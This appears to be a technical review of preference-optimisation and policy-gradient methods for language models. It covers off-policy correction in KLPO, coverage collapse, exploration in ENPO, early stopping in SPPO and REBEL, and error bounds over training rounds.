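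### Training on an older model's responses

In large training systems, waiting for the current policy to generate responses is often impractical because an agent's attempt at a task can last minutes. The machines that generate attempts therefore keep using the last checkpoint they received, and the learner trains on the results as they arrive. The data may come from a policy several updates old, and the lag varies between attempts.

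The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. The causes Zhang lists are sampling settings such as temperature, quantisation (storing numbers at lower precision) and differences in numerical code. Small discrepancies can add up over a long response. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.002 in the same direction, the log-probability of a 500-token response is off by 1, so its probability is off by a factor of 2.7.

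KLPO makes the sampler the starting point of the update. Let μ now be the policy that actually generated the data, including its temperature and numerical quirks. The target becomes

π_target(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(η s(y)) / Z_μ(x),

where Z_μ(x) is the average of exp(η s(y)) under μ. The system has to log the sampler's probabilities when it generates each response, since recomputing them later with the training software would bring back the mismatch.

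To see why this needs no importance weight, define the residual

e(y) = log[π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] − η s(y) + log Z_μ(x),

which equals log[π(y|x)/π_target(y|x)]. Maximising the KL-regularised objective directly is the same as minimising KL(π‖π_target). The gradient of that divergence is an average over responses from π, the policy in training. Rewriting it as an average over the available data gives

E_μ{[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] e(y) ∇log π(y|x)}.

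The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. Half the squared residual, averaged over the data, has the gradient

E_μ[e(y) ∇log π(y|x)].

The two expressions differ only by the ratio. A policy gradient needs this ratio because expected reward is an average over the new policy's responses. The regression can omit it because its equation must hold at every response, and reweighting the equations does not change their common solution.

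The sampler's probability still enters KLPO's regression, but inside a logarithm. If the new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response about 1% more likely, the log-ratio is about 10, while the importance weight is about e^10, or 22,000. A few such weights would dominate a batch, so PPO clips them, which biases the update. KLPO uses the log-ratio instead, so it has no importance weights to clip.

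The two gradients agree when π = μ and generally differ once π moves away from μ. If the target is not realisable, the two methods can also end at different policies, because the regression weights each error by how often the old sampler produced the response. Leaving out the ratio therefore reduces noise but does not fix poor coverage.

Anchoring at the sampler also limits how far old data can move the policy. Suppose μ is the original policy in the three-response example and training has already reached the exact update. Further responses from μ with the same scores have the same target, so every residual is zero and the policy does not change. If each pass were anchored at the newest policy instead, it would apply the same step again. KLPO therefore avoids overshooting when it reuses data, but that data can move the policy no more than one step from the old sampler.

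A batch usually mixes responses from several versions of the sampler, and each version has its own target. Zhang proves that, for a common score and step size, two samplers that can both produce every response have the same target only if they are identical. For example, if a step adds 1 to the log-odds between two responses, a sampler that starts at odds of 1 to 1 has a target of 2.7 to 1, and one that starts at 3 to 1 has a target of 8.2 to 1. If each sampler supplies half the data, the regression fits odds of about 4.4 to 1. This compromise depends on the mixture of lags, and a larger network would not remove it.

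KLPO also requires data that hasn't been filtered by outcome. Its implicit constant is an average over all the responses the sampler generates, so discarding those that fail or time out shifts the constant and biases the update. Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens by giving them zero probability, so the target gives them zero probability too, however good they are. So far the case for KLPO is mathematical, and Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

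### Coverage collapse and reference resets

When both responses come from π_t, coverage depends on the policy itself and can deteriorate during training. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the quantity C from their bound for exact rounds, computed for the current policy. C is the expected number of attempts the policy needs to produce an optimal response, so a lower C means better coverage.

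The paper's main negative result concerns REINFORCE, the policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO. For any ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt, exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response where the starting model needs at most six attempts on average, but REINFORCE makes this number much larger during training. Before REINFORCE comes within ε of the best possible reward and stays there, the number of attempts rises to a level exponential in 1/√ε, and the number of training steps needed is at least proportional to that level. The paper calls this coverage collapse. Expected reward increases during the collapse, so a reward curve would not reveal it.

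A policy-gradient step can raise expected reward while reducing coverage. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 and current probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the average reward is 0.73. Per unit of learning rate, the policy gradient changes each response's logit by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The best response has a larger advantage than the second-best, but the second-best is seven times as likely, so its logit rises by 0.119 while that of the best rises by only 0.027. After a step of size 1, expected reward has increased from 0.73 to 0.76, but the probability of the best response has fallen from 0.100 to 0.097.

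The exact mirror-descent update never lowers the probability of the best response, because it multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on the score. With η = 1, the best response's probability in this example would rise to 0.124.

A KL penalty towards the starting model does not remove the lower bound, which holds for any penalty weight. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after coverage has become exponentially bad. A strong penalty prevents the collapse in coverage but also most of the improvement. On the mathematics problem with a 5% success rate, a fixed reference and η = 1 limit the success rate to 12.5%.

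The remedy is to reset the reference after each round, using the newest policy as the reference for the next penalty. Every round can then use a strong penalty, and the small improvements accumulate. On the same problem, ten exact rounds at η = 1 raise the success rate to 99.9%. Mirror descent already includes these resets, since each update starts from π_t.

Huang and colleagues prove that this works even when the rounds are approximate. If the KL divergence from each new policy to its exact target stays below a tolerance, the bound on the final policy's shortfall after T rounds rises only from log C/(ηT) to log(2C)/(ηT), with C measured for the starting model. For most prompts (at least 79% with 100 rounds), every policy along the way also produces an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. In a simulation with exact gradients, REINFORCE stalled on a long reward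 plateau, while a version that reset its reference every 100 steps kept improving its coverage and converged faster.

In their analysis of REBEL, Gao and colleagues assume that the sampler covers good policies. Huang and colleagues show that π_t can supply that coverage when both responses come from it, because sufficiently accurate rounds preserve the coverage of the starting model. Their full guarantee for REBEL applies to the same softmax-linear policies as their results on the normalising constant, with rewards that are linear in the same features. They have not extended it to training a whole network.

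They also warn that online DPO, which samples from π_t but keeps the starting model as its reference, is prone to collapse. They argue that its squared-loss version has the same solution as the KL-regularised objective. Having the same solution does not guarantee the same training path, but the gradients support the warning. If the model generates new responses for every gradient step, the expected gradient of the pair loss is proportional to the policy gradient of that objective, so both follow the same path to collapse. With large batches and many steps per batch, the paths can differ.

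The first gradient step of every REBEL round is a REINFORCE step, so resetting after each step would turn REBEL into REINFORCE and remove the protection against collapse.

### Sampling from an explorer

Preserving the starting model's coverage is not enough if that coverage is poor. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a game in which the full version of INPO, which pulls the policy towards a reference policy with weight λ, makes no real progress until it has collected a number of samples exponential in 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, there is at least a 90% chance that the duality gap is still above a fixed constant after 1.8 billion samples.

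The exponential arises because a small λ only weakly discourages rare responses. Suppose the reference policy writes c with probability e^(−10), about once in 22,000 responses. The learner sees only a and b, finds that a wins 70% of their comparisons, and moves towards always writing a. But c beats a 70% of the time. With λ = 0.01, an opponent that always writes c gains 0.2 in win rate over an even game and incurs a penalty of only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. In general, a response that wins by a margin g remains worth writing until its reference probability falls to about e^(−g/λ). At that probability, finding it by chance takes about e^(g/λ) samples.

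This bound describes the worst case. The paper's experiments used λ of 0.0025 or less, where the bound would rule out progress within any feasible number of samples, yet INPO clearly improved on its starting model at the default setting. Useful responses must have been much easier to find in those experiments than in the worst case.

The proposed algorithm, ENPO, samples one response in each pair from an earlier policy and the other from an explorer, a separate policy that the algorithm chooses at the end of each round. INPO's fixed target of η/2 would be wrong for such pairs, so ENPO estimates each response's win rate against the current policy and fits the difference between the two win rates.

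To choose the explorer, ENPO looks for responses on which the existing data leave the new policy uncertain. Let π_{t+1} be the policy it has just fitted, π an alternative policy, and g(y) = log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π(y|x)] the disagreement between them. ENPO picks the explorer ν and the alternative π that maximise

(E_{π_t}[g(y)] − E_ν[g(y)])² / (κ₀ + D),

where κ₀ is a positive constant and D adds up, over past rounds, the average of [g(y) − g(y′)]² on the pairs collected in each round. The numerator is large when the explorer's responses would reveal a disagreement between the two policies. The denominator is small when the pairs collected so far have not revealed it.

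In the earlier example, the training pairs contained only a and c. Two fitted policies had zero loss, but one gave b a probability of 0.308 and the other gave it 0.628. Both give the same odds of a against c, so D is essentially zero. The numerator is 0.87 for an explorer that always outputs b, compared with 0.16 for one that outputs only a or c. ENPO would therefore sample b, whose probability the training data left undetermined.

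ENPO also adds a term that favors keeping the policy's recent responses likely. Averaged over many samples, this term amounts to a penalty on KL(π_t‖π). It discourages updates that lower the probability of all those responses together, which a pairwise loss alone permits. The paper proves that, with this term, the accumulated shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, without the exponential dependence on 1/λ. The theoretical version, however, re-estimates the win rates of all past responses in every round, which takes about a million comparisons in round 100.

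DENPO is the practical version. For each prompt, it takes one response from the previous round's policy and one from the explorer, and compares both with four responses from the current policy. It does not solve the maximisation above. Instead, it trains the explorer with a DPO loss on the same pairs, labelling as the winner whichever response gained more log-probability in the latest update. The objective behind this loss has the solution

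ν(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) [π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^(1/b),

where b is the DPO coefficient. With b = 1, the explorer is simply the new policy, and with b below 1 it exaggerates the latest change. In the three-response example, b = ½ gives an explorer with probabilities 0.582, 0.071 and 0.347, which is where a second update with the same scores would lead.

DENPO departs considerably from the theory, and the theorem for ENPO does not cover it. ENPO samples where the data cannot distinguish between policies, while DENPO samples further along the direction in which the policy is already moving. A rare, untested response could therefore stay rare and untested under DENPO. DENPO did outperform INPO at larger step sizes, but the comparison changed the pairs, the labels and the added penalty together, so it does not show that the explorer caused the improvement.

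## Solving each regression only partly

A round of training would reach the target policy if the optimiser ran until the loss stopped falling. Developers stop much earlier, often after a few hundred gradient steps. The policy they carry into the next round therefore depends on the optimiser and its learning rate as well as on the loss.

In Zhang's identity, the regression gradient differs from that of the KL-regularised reward only in leaving out the likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π_t(y|x). At the start of a round, that ratio is 1 for every response and all the log-ratios are zero, so both gradients reduce to

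−η E_{π_t}[(s(y) − s̄) ∇log π(y|x)],

where s̄ is the average score. One plain gradient step with learning rate α moves the weights by αη times the policy gradient. The two settings enter only as a product, so doubling η and halving α leaves the step unchanged. Only a full fit gives η its meaning in the mirror-descent update.

The first step can even change the relative probabilities of two responses in the wrong direction. In the three-response example with η = 10 and a separate logit for each response, a step with α = 1 changes each logit by the response's probability times η times its advantage. That raises a's logit by 0.10, lowers b's by 0.18 and raises c's by 0.08. The exact update would raise c's logit relative to a's, but this step lowers it because a is more probable under the model. Further steps on half the variance of the residuals correct the error.

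| Gradient steps | Log-ratio gap, a minus b | Log-ratio gap, a minus c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| 20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Exact update | 0.80 | −0.20 |

A developer who stopped after one step would have made about a third of the required change between a and b and none of the change between a and c.

Once the policy has moved, leaving out the likelihood ratio changes how fast training proceeds. An example is the mathematics problem with a 5% success rate and η = 10, using a model whose only adjustable number is the log-odds of a correct answer. The exact update raises the log-odds by 10. The regression moves them at a rate of 0.05 × 0.95 times the remaining distance, because its samples always come from the old policy. Maximising the regularised reward moves them at p(1 − p) times the remaining distance, where p is the current success rate.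 If we measure training as learning rate times number of steps and use exact average gradients, maximising the regularised reward reaches 50% success after 2.8 units and the regression after 7.3. But p(1 − p) shrinks as failures become rare, so the regression reaches 99% first, after about 30 units against 35.

### One Gauss–Newton step is a natural policy gradient

Gauss–Newton is a standard method for least squares. It approximates the model's predictions by a linear function of the weights and then solves the approximate problem exactly. Write g(y) for ∇log π_t(y|x) and δ for the change in the weights. Near π_t, the log-ratio of y is approximately g(y)·δ, so the REBEL loss becomes

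E[([g(y) − g(y′)]·δ − η[s(y) − s(y′)])²].

Setting its derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

E[(g(y) − g(y′))(g(y) − g(y′))ᵀ] δ = η E[(g(y) − g(y′))(s(y) − s(y′))].

If y and y′ are independent draws from π_t, every product that mixes the two responses averages to zero, because g itself averages to zero. The left side is then 2Fδ, where F = E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix, and the right side is 2η E[s(y)g(y)]. Therefore

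δ = η F⁻¹ E[s(y)g(y)].

This is the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001. The expectation is the ordinary policy gradient. Multiplying it by F⁻¹ corrects for some weight changes altering the policy much more than others, since KL(π‖π_t) is approximately ½δᵀFδ for a small step δ. When F has no inverse, the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest change that solves the equation. Gao and colleagues prove the result for a second response drawn from any base distribution μ. The averages then run over an equal mixture of π_t and μ, and each score is measured relative to the average under π_t.

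With a separate logit for each response, the log-ratio gaps are exactly linear in the logits, so one Gauss–Newton step reaches the exact mirror-descent update. Plain gradient descent needed about 20 steps to get close to it. In a neural network, the log-ratios are approximately linear only near the current weights, so a single Gauss–Newton step matches the mirror-descent update only when η is small.

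The matrix F has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10^19 entries for a model with 7 billion weights. REBEL therefore uses AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately and ignores how the weights interact. Gao and colleagues say the Fisher correction is what distinguishes their method from leave-one-out REINFORCE, but that correction belongs to the Gauss–Newton version of REBEL. The version they trained has to approach the same solution through repeated steps.

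REBEL's summarisation results give some indication of how much the repeated steps help. For each batch of 512 prompts, REBEL made four passes over the sampled pairs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, its summaries beat the human-written ones in 78.1% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 1.7 over three runs. Leave-one-out REINFORCE won 74.2% with two responses per prompt and 77.9% with four, and PPO won 77.6%. The REINFORCE and PPO figures come from other papers, so differences in implementation could explain the four-point gap between REBEL and two-response REINFORCE. At most, the results suggest that extra steps on two responses can help about as much as sampling two more.

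### When the network cannot represent the target

Longer training helps only if the loss has its minimum in a useful place. When no setting of the weights produces the target policy π*, the regression and reward maximisation end at different policies. With the true log Z(x), Zhang notes, the regression minimises

E_{π_t}[log²(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))],

while maximising the KL-regularised reward minimises

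KL(π‖π*) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))].

The squared error includes every response that the old policy generates, even those to which the new policy now assigns almost no probability. The KL divergence averages over the new policy's responses, so these unlikely responses contribute almost nothing to it, however far their probabilities fall below the target.

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with current probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The short and long answers score 1, the medium one scores 0, and η = 5. The network has one adjustable parameter, θ, which controls length. The network multiplies the long answer's probability by e^θ and the short answer's by e^(−θ) before renormalising, so it cannot raise both relative to the medium answer.

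| | Short | Medium | Long | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| Target policy | 0.397 | 0.007 | 0.596 | 0.99 |
| Best KL-regularised reward | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.99 |
| Regression with the true log Z | 0.011 | 0.188 | 0.802 | 0.81 |
| Pair loss | 0.107 | 0.447 | 0.446 | 0.55 |

Reward maximisation puts nearly all the probability on the long answer and almost none on the short one. Minimising the pair loss barely changes the policy, because favouring longer answers widens the gap between short and long, which should stay at zero. Using the true log Z(x) helps because it sets a target for each response, and the medium answer's probability can fall to its target only if θ is large. The pair loss and the regression with the true log Z(x) have the same solution when the target is realisable, but here it is not, and their solutions are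 far apart.

One formula covers both reward maximisation and the pair loss. Let k be −1, 0 or 1 for the short, medium and long answers. The solution satisfies

θ = η Cov(k, s)/Var(k)

in both cases, but reward maximisation takes the covariance and variance under the fitted policy, while the pair loss takes them under π_t. Fresh samples reduce the difference. If a second round starts from the pair-loss policy, short answers are already rarer in the data, and the average score rises from 0.55 to 0.85.

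The methods can give the same result even when the target is unrealisable. For the network that could not distinguish b from c, reward maximisation gives the same gap of 0.4 as the pair loss, because no available policy changes the ratio of b to c.

### What η controls in SPPO

With SPPO's published settings, a practical run can be far from its target. At η = 1,000, a win rate of 0.8 sets a target log-ratio of 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 300. For a 500-token response, reaching this target would make each token about 1.8 times as likely on average. In the pipeline Wu and colleagues describe, each round makes only one pass over its share of the prompts, about 20,000.

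The model card for UCLA-AGI's *Mistral7B-PairRM-SPPO*, a variant of the paper's 7-billion-parameter model, lists a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 64, which gives about 312 gradient steps per round. It also lists an 18-pass schedule, stopped after one pass, with a warm-up that raises the learning rate from zero over the first 10% of the schedule. The warm-up would take about 560 of the roughly 5,600 scheduled steps, so with these settings the round ends while the learning rate is still rising, at a little over half its nominal value.

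The optimiser, RMSProp, divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the scale of the loss. The learning rates over 312 steps sum to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. A weight moves about that far if all the steps push it in the same direction, and less if they conflict. The sum would have been 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ if the learning rate had been at its full value throughout.

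For small weight changes, the change in a response's log-probability is the sum of each weight's change times the corresponding gradient. Even if every weight moved in the response's favour at every step, adding 300 would require the absolute values of those gradients to sum to about 7 million, an average of 0.001 over 7.2 billion weights. This does not rule out an increase of 300, but each prompt appears in only one of the 312 steps, as one of 64 in its batch, so most of the change in a response's probability must come from generalisation from other prompts.

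The summarisation models that Gao and colleagues trained with REBEL ended an entire run at a KL divergence of about 30 from their starting point, meaning the log-ratio averaged about 30 over the final model's own summaries. This is only a rough guide to what one round of SPPO might achieve, because those summaries were at most 53 tokens long and the learning rate was different.

Suppose a response with a win rate of 0.8 does reach a log-ratio ℓ of 30. SPPO's gradient for a response is proportional to

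η[(w − ½) − ℓ/η] ∇log π(y|x),

where w is the win rate. RMSProp cancels the factor η in front, so η affects training only through the term ℓ/η, which weakens the push as the response approaches its target.

| η | Target log-ratio | Push remaining at a log-ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | Reversed |
| 100 | 30 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 99% |

By this calculation, raising η from 1,000 to 10,000 would change very little, but lowering it to 100 would have a large effect. At the published value of 1,000, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves. A log-ratio of 30 for a win rate of 0.8 corresponds to an effective step size of 100, a tenth of the nominal value.

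(The calculation uses the loss as Wu and colleagues publish it. RMSProp would also cancel a constant that multiplied the whole loss. A code change that shrank the target but not the log-ratio would bring the target closer and make η matter more.)

Stopping early also prevents an extreme result. With η = 1,000, the exact update would multiply the odds of a response with a win rate of 0.8 over one with a win rate of 0.7 by e^100. The model would almost always write the response the judge scored highest, even if that score was a mistake. The short training run therefore limits how far the model moves, as the KL penalty is supposed to do in theory, and fitting the published target more closely could easily produce a worse model.

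This weakens Wu and colleagues' argument that separate targets for the winner and loser stop both probabilities from falling. Those targets add a penalty of ½(u + v)², where u and v are the two log-ratios divided by η. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start of a round. If the two log-probabilities later fall by a total of 10, then u + v = −0.01, and the penalty's coefficient in the gradient is about 1% of the coefficient that pushes the two responses apart. If SPPO keeps good responses likely in practice, this penalty is probably not the main reason.

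Other methods run under similar conditions. For REBEL's Llama-3 model, Gao and colleagues set η to 10^6 in the first round, 10^4 in the second and 100 in the third, with the same learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ each time. A reward difference of 0.1 then sets target gaps of 100,000, 1,000 and 10, of which only the last looks attainable in one pass over the data. The first round can hardly have been 10,000 times as large a step as the third. (AdamW normalises gradients much as RMSProp does, except when they are so small that the constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero takes over.)

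Xu and colleagues used η up to 200, and each prompt entered only one of the 16 gradient steps in a round. Runs this short may stop well before they reach the policy that their chi-squared formula describes. If they do, the formula explains less of the observed stability than the theory suggests.

The step size η should matter more when the model can reach its regression targets, as in REBEL's summarisation runs, where η was about 1 and rewards mostly lay between −10 and 10. Gao and colleagues varied η on the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

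| | η = 0.3 | η = 0.7 | η = 1.0 | η = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from starting model | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| Reward-model score | 1.37 | 1.60 | 2.44 | 1.76 |
| Win rate against human summaries, % | 55.5 | 59.9 | 70.2 | 62.5 |

The policy moves further as η grows up to 1, as the theory predicts, but at η = 2 it moves less than at η = 1. Exact updates would have moved it further at η = 2 after the same number of rounds, even with the small KL penalty that these runs included in the reward. The reversal must therefore come from imperfect fits, limited samples or variation between runs, and the comparison has no error bars to help tell these apart.

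### Measured regression error

Few papers report how well their policies fit the regression. Gao and colleagues plot the REBEL loss during training of the 6.9-billion-parameter summarisation model and describe it as relatively low given the range of the rewards, but their text gives no numerical value for the error.

The range of the rewards is a poor standard for judging the regression error. When the loss divides the log-ratio gap by η, a policy that has not changed has an error equal to the average squared reward difference between the two summaries in a pair. If the rewards of summaries for the same post have a standard deviation of 1, that error is 2. This is small compared with the largest possible squared difference, 400, even though the regression has learned nothing.

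The loss can also fall during a run without the fit improving. As the policy concentrates on fewer kinds of summary, the two responses in a pair become more alike and their rewards move closer together. The paper's generation settings include a temperature of 0.1, which favours the most likely tokens. If that setting applied during training, two summaries of the same post would be similar from the start.

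Comparing the loss on new pairs from the same round before and after the gradient steps would be more informative. With numerical scores, a perfect fit brings that loss to zero, so the fraction by which it falls shows how much of the update the policy has carried out. The comparison would work less well with binary labels, because most of the loss remains even after the exact update.

Gao and colleagues expect small errors because the regression model is the policy itself, a large and highly flexible transformer. A flexible network is more likely to be able to represent the target, but it may not reach it in a few hundred steps. They also give a linear example, in which the error typically scales as d/n for d features and n training pairs. With 512 pairs in a batch, this ratio is small only if d is well below 512. Xu and colleagues instead assume that the optimiser gets within a fixed tolerance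 of the lowest possible loss.

A larger regression error weakens what each round's fit can guarantee. Under REBEL's coverage bound, if the mean squared error is 1 and the coverage coefficient is 5, the estimate of how much better another policy is can be off by up to √5, or about 2.2 reward points. For comparison, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's reward score rose by only 2.8 points over its entire training run.

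## How errors add up over rounds

Each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced, errors included. Mirror descent multiplies the current probabilities by new factors and never revisits the old ones. To follow an error through training, let e_t(y) be the amount by which the fitted log-ratio of y in round t exceeds η s_t(y), ignoring any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. Adding the log-ratio equations of T rounds gives

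log π_T(y|x) = log π_0(y|x) + η Σ_t s_t(y) + Σ_t e_t(y) − constant.

The constant collects the normalising constants and the shared offsets. Fitting errors therefore enter the final log-probabilities by addition, exactly as scores do.

If every fit errs by 0.05 in favour of one response, the errors sum to 1.0 after 20 rounds, which multiplies the odds of that response against any other by e, about 2.7. Errors that vary independently around zero partly cancel. If their typical size is 0.05, their sum after 20 rounds is typically 0.05√20, or about 0.22. Label noise mostly cancels in this way, but a poor normalising constant or a lopsided selection of pairs can cause errors in the same direction every round.

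A permanent pull towards a fixed reference policy, as in the full version of INPO, gradually shrinks the effect of earlier rounds, including their errors. If each round removes 10% of the accumulated log-ratio to the reference and adds an error of 0.05, an accumulated error E becomes 0.9E + 0.05. Starting from zero, it reaches about 0.44 after 20 rounds and never passes 0.5, where the pull removes as much error as each round adds. But the pull shrinks the accumulated scores at the same rate, so it does not improve the ratio of scores to steady errors.

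That ratio determines how a long run without a pull ends. Dividing a steady error by η gives the equivalent error in the score. With η = 1, favouring a response by 0.05 per round has the same effect as adding 0.05 to its reward. If the response is really 0.1 worse than the best one, its probability still shrinks toward zero. If it is only 0.03 worse, it ends up with nearly all the probability, and more rounds push its share closer to 1.

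### When later scores depend on earlier errors

These sums hold the scores fixed and ignore how errors affect the next round's data. Fresh sampling helps to correct errors that made a response too likely, but it is less effective when they made it too unlikely, because the response is then sampled less often. If errors add up to −2 for a response with probability 1%, it appears about once in 730 samples instead of once in 100.

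Win rates add another kind of feedback because they change with the policy. In the three-response example, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, suppose that η = 2 and every fit favours a by 0.05. With fixed scores, this error would raise a's log-odds without limit. But as a becomes more common, the win rate of c rises and that of b falls. The policy can stop changing only where 2w(y) plus the error is the same for all three responses, which happens when a, b and c have probabilities of 0.333, 0.292 and 0.375. The error therefore benefits c, while a has the same one-third probability as at the true equilibrium. The duality gap at this point is 0.017, so the damage is limited, but it is hard to trace the error to its source by looking at which response gained.

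### REBEL's bound over many rounds

For a fixed reward, Gao and colleagues bound the combined effect of all rounds. They assume that in each round, the fitted policy predicts the difference in reward between a response from π_t and one from the base distribution μ with a mean squared error of at most ε.

The proof starts by treating the error as part of the reward. Let d_t(y) be the fitted log-ratio divided by η, minus the reward. Then

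π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp(η[r(x,y) + d_t(y)]),

with no approximation. REBEL with imperfect fits is exact mirror descent on a slightly wrong reward that changes every round.

Next comes the standard argument for exact updates, which works for any sequence of rewards. Let A_t(y) be the wrong reward r + d_t minus its average under π_t. For any comparison policy π*,

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π*‖π_t) − η E_{π*}[A_t] + log E_{π_t}[exp(η A_t)].

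If no A_t exceeds A in size and η is at most 1/A, the last term is at most η²A². Now add up the T equations. The divergences in the middle cancel, and the final one cannot be negative, so the average of E_{π*}[A_t] over the rounds is at most

KL(π*‖π_0)/(ηT) + ηA².

If the starting policy is uniform over |Y| responses, the divergence is at most log|Y|, and the best step size gives a bound of 2A√(log|Y|/T).

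It remains to replace the wrong reward with the right one. The true advantage of π* over π_t differs from E_{π*}[A_t] by the average of d_t(y) − d_t(y*), with y drawn from π_t and y* from π*. This is the comparison error that the coverage coefficient C controls, so it is at most √(Cε). The published proof bounds several pieces separately and obtains √(10Cε). On average over the T policies, the shortfall in reward against π* is therefore at most

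2A√(log|Y|/T) + √(10Cε),

which the theorem states as O(√(1/T) + √(Cε)). At least one of the policies must do as well as the average, so the bound also covers the best of them, though not necessarily the last.

The first term reflects the distance between the starting policy and π*. It enters the total only once, so its average per round shrinks as training continues. The second term is an error that recurs in every round, so its average stays the same. With ε = 0.01 and C = 5, √(Cε) is 0.22 regardless of the number of rounds. Only a better regression or a better sampler lowers the second term.

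For a fixed amount of data, more rounds can increase the second term. If ε is inversely proportional to the number of pairs per round, doubling the rounds while halving the pairs in each cuts the first term by 29% and raises the second by 41%.

Besides a small average error, the theorem requires the limit A to hold for the fitted advantage of every response, including those that no sampler produced, so it again imposes a condition on unseen text. The uniform starting policy is another weakness. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log|Y| is 1,037, and the step size in the proof is small enough only if there are at least that many rounds. Starting from a pretrained model could do better, because the proof depends on KL(π*‖π_0) rather than log|Y| itself.

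When the scores are win rates, the same argument bounds the duality gap of the average policy by 4A√(log|Y|/T) + 2√(10Cε). (Gao and colleagues use preference scores from −1 to 1, which doubles the gap.) The coefficient C must now cover every policy, because an equilibrium must hold up against every opponent. It equals one divided by the smallest probability that μ gives to any response. This is 5 for a sampler with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but extremely large for a language model. Gao and colleagues conjecture that general preferences require stronger coverage, and leave open how much is necessary.

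### A recursion for the failure rate

Xu and colleagues compare each policy with the one before it. Let F_t be one minus the average reward, which for 0/1 rewards is the failure rate. Their bound has the form

F_{t+1} ≤ (1 − γ)F_t + b,

where γ is the fraction of the failures that the method's ideal update would remove. (The paper writes η_t for this fraction, which is unrelated to the step size here.) The error b is proportional to

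e^(B₊/2) [B√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √ε_opt + √(target error)].

The terms in the brackets are the errors from limited samples, incomplete optimisation and inaccurate targets. The sampling term shrinks as the number of samples n increases. It grows with the number of policies |Π| in the model class and with B, the largest absolute log-ratio. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

If γ and b stay constant, the bound on the failure rate falls towards b/γ. With γ = 0.2 and b = 0.01, this limit is 0.05. If the failure rate starts at 0.95, the bound is 0.147 after 10 rounds and 0.060 after 20. A method that corrects itself quickly tolerates larger errors in each round, because later rounds shrink those errors faster.

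In practice γ changes as the model improves, and errors are most dangerous at the start. Take 0/1 rewards and η = 1. At a success rate of 5%, an exact update raises success by 7.5 percentage points. If errors can lower the success rate by as much as 8 points per round, the recursion doesn't guarantee any progress. At a starting rate of 6%, the exact gain is 8.8 points, and the success rate still climbs to about 87% over repeated rounds with the same worst-case error.

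The factor e^(B₊/2) connects this bound to REBEL's. B₊ is the most the policy can raise a response's log-probability, so e^(B₊) acts as a coverage coefficient for the next target when responses are sampled from the current policy. At 5% success and a large step size, e^(B₊) must be about 20. REBEL's theorem needs coverage of a distant policy that may be far better than the current one, whereas the recursion only needs coverage of a policy one step ahead. In exchange, the recursion divides the error by γ.

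For the mean-score method, the first version of the analysis includes a target error term that more samples cannot remove. It is of order η²p(1 − p)², where p is the success rate, or about 4.5 when p = 0.05 and η = 10. A refined proof eliminates this term. The individual targets are still wrong, but the requirement that probabilities sum to one returns the fitted policy to the chi-squared-regularised solution. With enough samples, the method therefore reaches its own ideal update, and its only remaining disadvantage is the slower rate of that update.

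The analysis assumes that the model can represent every ideal target and that the model class is finite. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has log|Π| of about 78 billion, so the statistical term would be tiny only with far more than 78 billion samples per round. The recursion shows how errors propagate, but it cannot be used to predict the error floor of a real training run.

### Bounds for one round, and bounds without errors

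For DNO, Rosset and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted policy and its exact target in a single round. They measure it by total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of responses. Its square, averaged over prompts, is at most of order

C_t R² log(|Π|/δ)/N,

where N is the number of training pairs, R limits the size of the log-ratios and C_t is a coverage coefficient. C_t compares the disagreement between the fitted and target policies on pairs drawn from those two policies with their disagreement on the training pairs.

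The paper states, without proof, that these errors should add to the guarantee for exact updates. A small total variation distance is not enough to prove this. If a fit cuts a response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, the distance changes by less than a millionth, but the log-probability falls by 6.9. If exact updates raise the response's log-odds by 1 per round, recovery takes about seven rounds. The proof for exact updates tracks KL(π*‖π_t), which reflects such drops when π* favours the response.

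DNO's exact target π_{t+1} is guaranteed to beat π_t with probability at least ½ + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/η, so a sufficiently accurate fit also beats π_t more than half the time. With cyclic preferences, however, the policy can beat its predecessor in every round and still move away from equilibrium, as happens with the exact updates in the three-response example.

Wu and colleagues' theorem for SPPO covers only exact updates, so it does not describe how errors from estimated win rates, the constant ½ or early stopping accumulate.

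The June 2026 result in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* does include sampling error. In round t, the paper's algorithm, ENPO, draws t new pairs and compares every stored response with t opponents, so the estimates improve over training. If each round's error shrinks as 1/√t, the sum over T rounds grows only as √T and the average goes to zero. In the earlier example, errors of 0.05/√t would sum to 0.38 after 20 rounds, compared with 1.0 for a steady 0.05.

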